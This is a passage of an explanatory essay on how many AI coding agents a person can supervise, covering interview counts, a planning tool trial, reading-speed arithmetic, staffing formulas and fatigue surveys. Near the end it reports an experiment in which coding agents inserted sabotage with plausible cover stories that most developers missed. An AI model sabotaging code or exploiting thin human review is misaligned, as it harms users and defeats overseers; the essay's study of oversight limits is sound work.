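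Other experiments also suggest that no single group size is best. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks in total but worked less efficiently when the group doubled to 20 agents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%. *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports that coordinating 50 or 100 agents was largely beyond the models tested. *CollabSim* (2026) found that agents in larger groups had less shared understanding of the task in a manufacturing game. They had more in an investment game, mostly because they all learned not to trust one another. People also coordinate worse in larger groups, but *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that the decline was often steeper for language models.

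Group size can change what agents decide. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes experiments in which groups built from the same model and doing the same task reached opposite outcomes only because one group was larger. A supervisor who tests five agents and then runs fifty may therefore have to test the larger group from scratch.

A supervisor's load depends on how much output needs checking. Sixteen agents that each fix a different bug give the supervisor sixteen fixes to check, but only one answer if they all agree on the name of a country.

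## How many AI agents people can supervise, as measured

In most counts, one person runs three or four AI agents at a time. The most detailed count comes from Long and colleagues at Microsoft Research. In June 2026 they asked 14 developers how many coding sessions they ran side by side, where a session is one agent working in its own window. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. The most they had ever run was between three and eight, except for one developer who sent small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

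The invitation was for people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions. Developers who had tried parallel work and settled on two were unlikely to take part, so three is close to the lowest answer the interviews could have produced. All 14 participants worked in the same research organisation, half of them as PhD interns. They estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time on parallel sessions and 6% coding without AI, so they probably used AI more than most developers.

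Developers usually started another session because they were waiting for the first one. This works until several agents need something at once. Several developers discovered late that an agent had stopped to ask a question. One returned to a window and couldn't remember, or even find, what its agent was supposed to be doing. Another found that when two agents' work overlapped, reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after the other would have.

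### What a planning and monitoring tool changed

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that runs alongside a developer's usual coding agents. Its planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same file, and proposes which agent should do each task and in what order. A logger saves and summarises each session. A dashboard shows a card for each agent. The card blinks when the agent has a question, hits an error or stalls, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished.

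Sixteen other developers, nearly all with limited experience of parallel work, tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. Each spent up to 20 minutes on a dating app and up to 20 on a shopping app, using ParallelPilot for one and only GitHub Copilot, an ordinary coding assistant, for the other. The researchers varied the order and which tool was used for which app. Each app had six tickets, or written requests for changes to the software.

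| Average per participant | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
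| Succeeded in redirecting an agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and people ran about one more agent at their busiest. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Participants noticed much more often when an agent needed them, but felt no better at correcting it. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

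Some participants also felt they knew less about the work when they used ParallelPilot. Without it, they had to work out what each agent was doing every time they switched windows, which was tiresome but refreshed their memory. One person who preferred working without the tool said of using it, "I [ended up] not thinking as hard."

The 63% gain applies only to implementing tickets, because participants didn't have to review or merge the code. With ParallelPilot they finished a ticket every two and a quarter minutes on average, which leaves little time to read the result. The researchers compared the recordings with the code to confirm that each reported ticket matched a real change, but they didn't measure how well participants verified the work.

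The peak of 3.25 agents is also weak evidence for a natural limit. ParallelPilot's default plan uses three agents, a number the researchers took from the interviews, so the peak isn't independent of the interview figure. The tickets also limited how many agents could work at once. In each project, two tickets changed the same file, two formed a chain in which one depended on the other, and two stood alone, so at most four agents could work at once without conflicts.

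### Do these counts confirm Cowan's limit?

The developers' usual three sessions fit well with Cowan's estimate that working memory holds three to five chunks. Their complaints sound like memory failures, and the tool that helped them kept track of things they had been trying to remember. Someone who believes each agent takes up a chunk could reasonably see all this as confirmation.

*Cognitive Load and Agent Supervision Limits*, a page of design notes for systems in which an operator works with several agents, gives four to six agents as the number one operator can track in normal operations. In support, it cites Cowan's limit of about four independent items. Even if each agent counted as one item, a limit of about four would not allow six agents.

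The same notes also estimate that three agents may be too many when they produce a lot of output and the operator has manual tasks as well. They state at the outset that the number varies with how fast the agents produce output and how hard it is to evaluate. This is sensible, but it makes the four chunks unnecessary. An operator with six slow agents may have the same amount of work as one with three fast agents.

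On this other reading, people stop at three or four agents because those take up all their time. Both readings predict a small number for developers who give agents short tasks and answer frequent questions, but the predictions differ when the tasks change. If each agent takes up a chunk, the number a person can supervise should stay much the same whatever the agents are doing, whereas if time is the limit, it should rise when agents need attention less often.

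The developer who ran 20 sessions was also the one who, with only a few sessions running, couldn't remember what an agent in another window was doing. The 20 sessions were for small issues that didn't affect one another. One case proves little, but this one is hard to explain if every agent takes up a chunk of working memory.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook (2026)*, a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, shows the same contrast within one product. It compares three interactive sessions that ask frequent questions to three colleagues interrupting at once. It also describes a batch command that splits a large change into 5 to 30 units and gives each to a background agent with its own copy of the files. It identifies the burden of human decisions as the main constraint on running agents in parallel, and background agents ask for fewer decisions while they work.

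Tunguz, an investor who blogs about software, could barely manage four agents. The agents asked for clarification and permission, and took anywhere from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. He mentions the traditional span of seven but attributes his own limit to his tools rather than his brain. He reports that very productive engineers manage 10 to 15 agents by specifying every task in detail, leaving the agents to finish, and reviewing the work afterwards. They discard half of it and start again with better instructions, so they get five to seven usable results per round. These are anecdotes, but working memory presumably doesn't explain the difference between him and the engineers.

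The forgetting is mostly a failure of record-keeping. Seven of the 14 developers kept written logs of their sessions, and ParallelPilot's logger writes such logs automatically.

Working memory could still be the limit when agents' tasks affect one another and change quickly, as with the fire officer's crews. Developers mostly avoid that situation, and 11 of the 14 divided their work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. Nobody seems to have tested the idea properly by measuring developers' working memory and then counting the agents they supervise.

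### Nobody can read everything an agent writes

A supervisor's reading speed can be compared with how fast agents write. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a token is about three quarters of an English word on average. Adults read non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute, which is about 317 tokens a minute (238 ÷ 0.75), or 5.3 a second.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports how fast agents wrote in about 4,300 logged sessions that 43 developers ran in their daily work between September 2025 and June 2026. The median speed was 46.8 tokens a second for Claude Code and 33.9 for OpenAI's Codex. While writing, these agents therefore produce text six to nine times as fast as a person can read it.

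Agents also spend time running tools, such as tests, and write nothing while the tools run. Including that time, the agents in the logs wrote 186.9 million tokens in 2,783 hours of work, or 18.7 tokens a second. This is still 3.5 times reading speed, so someone who did nothing but read all day could get through about 28% of what one constantly working agent wrote.

Some of that text is reasoning that the logs contain only in encrypted form, which made up 41% of Codex's tokens. If the share is similar for Claude, the readable part arrives at about 11 tokens a second, or twice reading speed. But code takes longer to read than prose. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. They also cite a figure from Anthropic that a single request to its coding agent leads to about 3,200 words of output, which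 would take 13 minutes to read.

Nobody can read everything written by even one agent that works without pause, so anyone who supervises several agents reads only a sample of their output. How many agents they can supervise depends on how much of each agent's output they read.

Often a person needs to check only a small sample of an agent's work. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on how people and agents should hand over tasks, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish tasks by how easy it is to verify the result. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so the person who asked for it needn't read each step. Open-ended research has no such check, and they expect it to need either a very trustworthy agent or expensive human oversight. They also want stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

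People can also reduce how much they have to read. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents, then looked for the same patterns in Reddit discussions. They found that developers put more effort into the plan before an agent started, gave part of the checking to other agents, and turned corrections they kept repeating into reusable instructions. Handing checks to other agents saves the most reading, but the developer then has to know how well those agents find mistakes.

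### Short tasks and long tasks

We can now put measured times into the fan-out formula, which gives the number of agents as the time each works alone divided by the time it needs from the supervisor, plus one. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the agent took a median of 38 seconds to deal with a request. The mean was 4.3 minutes because a few requests took much longer, with one in a hundred taking more than 44 minutes.

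Suppose that writing each request takes the supervisor one minute, and that the supervisor then reads a share s of what the agent wrote. Reading everything would take 3.5 times as long as the agent worked, so for a request that keeps the agent busy for T minutes,

fan-out = T / (1 + 3.5 × s × T) + 1

| How long the agent works on a request | Supervisor reads nothing | Reads 1% | Reads 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
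| 38 seconds | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 4.3 minutes | 5.3 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 44 minutes | 45 | 18 | 3.7 |
| 8 hours | 481 | 28 | 3.8 |

With very short requests, a supervisor can hardly run two agents, even without reading any of their output, because writing the requests takes up the supervisor's time. Longer tasks let a supervisor who reads nothing run many more agents. They help much less if the supervisor reads a tenth of the output, since an agent that works ten times as long produces ten times as much to read. As tasks get longer, the one minute spent writing each request soon stops mattering, and the number of agents approaches 1 + 1/(3.5 × s), where s is the share of the output read. For a tenth, that is just under four.

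A calculation that doesn't involve memory can therefore produce a limit of four agents. The tenth is an invented figure, and a supervisor who read a twentieth instead could run nearly seven agents, an equally accidental match with Miller's number. The workable numbers are lower because the calculation also leaves out the waiting when several agents finish together.

Longer tasks are becoming more common as agents improve, so a supervisor can keep more agents running each year without getting any better at checking their work. The number of agents a person can check rises only if a smaller share of their work needs reading, for example because the agents make fewer mistakes or a program can test the results.

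In the logs, agents were also idle for most of the time a session was open. The time between an agent's answer and the developer's next message made up 92% of session time, though much of that was nights and weekends. When Zhu and colleagues capped each gap at an hour, the share fell to 64%, so agents were working 36% of the time. At that rate, a developer with three open sessions has, on average, about one agent working. The developers in the interviews may have kept their agents busier, but their figure of three was for sessions, while Olsen and Wood counted only the robots that were moving.

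### The human-agent ratio

Microsoft calls this question the human-agent ratio in its 2025 *Work Trend Index*, an annual report on office work. According to the newsletter Forward Future, Microsoft asks leaders in the report to work out how many agents they need for which tasks, and how many people they need to guide them. Both people and agents sit idle if there are too few agents per person, and people can't keep up with the judgments and decisions if there are too many.

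That is true of any quantity with a best value, and it doesn't help anyone find the value. Creative Strategies' *Microsoft’s latest Work Trend Index and the Birth of the Frontier Firm*, an account of a presentation by Microsoft's Alexia Cambon, gives examples ranging from two or three agents per person in human resources to perhaps 300 in supply chains, where many tasks are repetitive. These figures are only illustrations, but they differ by a factor of at least a hundred, so whoever chose them wasn't thinking of a limit set by the supervisor's mental capacity.

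Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) records 15 times as many active agents in Microsoft's office software as a year earlier. An agent counts as active if someone used it on at least one day out of 28, or if it completed one run on its own. The report also lists questions that companies should be able to answer, including who reviews the agents' performance. A company could have thousands of active agents without knowing who reviews them.

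*Human-Agent Ratio* (Shah, 2026), a guide for the software company Augment Code, gives a formula for how many agents a team can supervise. It takes the hours the team is willing to spend on oversight, subtracts the hours it already spends reviewing code that people wrote, and divides the rest by the hours each agent needs. Those include reviewing the agent's code and one to three hours a week for things like permissions and records.

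In Shah's first example, eight engineers work on a service that earns the company money. They set aside 80 of their 320 weekly hours for oversight, and human-written code takes up 40 of those. Each agent proposes eight changes a week, which take an hour and a quarter each to review, and needs two more hours of administration, for a total of 12 hours. The remaining 40 hours are enough for three agents. In another example, six engineers do routine maintenance. They set aside half their time for oversight and have 100 hours left for agents. Their changes are small and take 15 minutes each to review, so each agent takes seven hours a week and the team can run 14.

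The number three appears here too, but as the number of agents for eight people. The maintenance team has six times as many agents per engineer because its changes are small and easy to reverse and because it accepts more oversight time. If the first team also allowed half its time for oversight, it could run ten agents instead of three. Shah made up the inputs, and Augment Code sells tools for running agents, but a team could put in its own figures and get a useful answer.

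Shah's examples also imply that a reviewer checks only three or four lines of code a minute, five to twelve times slower than the reading speed that Long and colleagues cite. The slower rate seems plausible because a reviewer has to think about whether the code is right. The reading calculation therefore overestimates how much a supervisor can review.

### Fatigue among people who oversee AI

Another figure of three comes from a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) summarises the article that BCG researchers wrote for the *Harvard Business Review*. People who used two AI tools at once reported being considerably more productive than people who used one. The design studio Big Medium's blog quotes the article as finding a smaller gain from a third tool. According to Fortune (2026), reported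 productivity "plummeted" among people who used four or more.

The Decoder, a news site about AI, presents this as a limit of three tools and compares it to the ceiling on ordinary multitasking. But the survey counted tools, not agents. A developer with 20 agents in Claude Code is using one tool, while someone who switches between a chatbot, a translator, an image generator and a meeting summariser is using four and may be supervising no agents. The survey also measured how productive people felt. Some people may use four tools because none works well for them.

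The survey's findings on oversight are more relevant. Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of monitoring reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than workers whose tools needed little. One engineering manager described "working harder to manage the tools than to actually solve the problem". These comparisons are based on how much oversight the tools needed, not how many tools workers used, so they support a limit on workload better than a limit on the number of agents. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show that the oversight caused the fatigue. People in demanding jobs may have more of both.

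Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the AI users surveyed said they had experienced this kind of mental fatigue. Most people who use AI at work therefore haven't had it, or don't describe it that way. Workers who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk, and they were often early adopters whom colleagues saw as high performers. Companies tend to learn what is possible from such people, and may base their expectations of everyone else on them.

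### Agents running and agents checked

The number of agents a person can supervise can mean the number they can keep running or the number whose work they can properly check. The session counts in this section all measure running agents. A developer who starts 20 agents and carefully reads the work of three has a fan-out of 20, but is supervising only three in the second sense, which is the one that matters when something goes wrong.

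People may check agents' work less than they think. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that coding agents had inserted into the code. Even when a monitor displayed a warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common explanation was that they had barely reviewed it. Sabotage is harder to spot than an honest mistake, because the agent may supply a plausible cover story, but the result shows that a person can run far more agents than they actually check.

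People who test military systems worry about the same gap. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which operators oversaw robots and vehicles less well when they had several to watch under time pressure. It describes a hypothetical officer who approves changes as an AI system reassigns units' tasks. The system sends changes fastest when the fighting is most intense, so the officer has the least time when the decisions matter most. The paper notes that approval rates rise both when the system gets more reliable and when approving becomes a habit, so it recommends that testers record how often operators reject a recommendation, and why.

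Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to find out how many agents one expert can oversee dependably, without getting too tired and "with an acceptably low error rate". They don't propose a number, and expect it to depend on the task, the agents' reliability, and how much the organisation values low cost over accuracy. Their standard is higher than that of any count so far, because the interviews and the ParallelPilot test measured neither fatigue over a working week nor the errors that supervisors missed.

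Researchers could test the error rate fairly easily by giving developers the same tickets with two, four and eight agents, planting a few faults in the agents' code, and making the developers responsible for what they accept. Plotting the faults missed against the number of agents would let a company find its own limit, once it had decided how many faults it could tolerate. *Cognitive Load and Agent Supervision Limits* calls for this kind of measurement before anyone decides how many agents to deploy, and notes that no published study has made one for agents based on language models.
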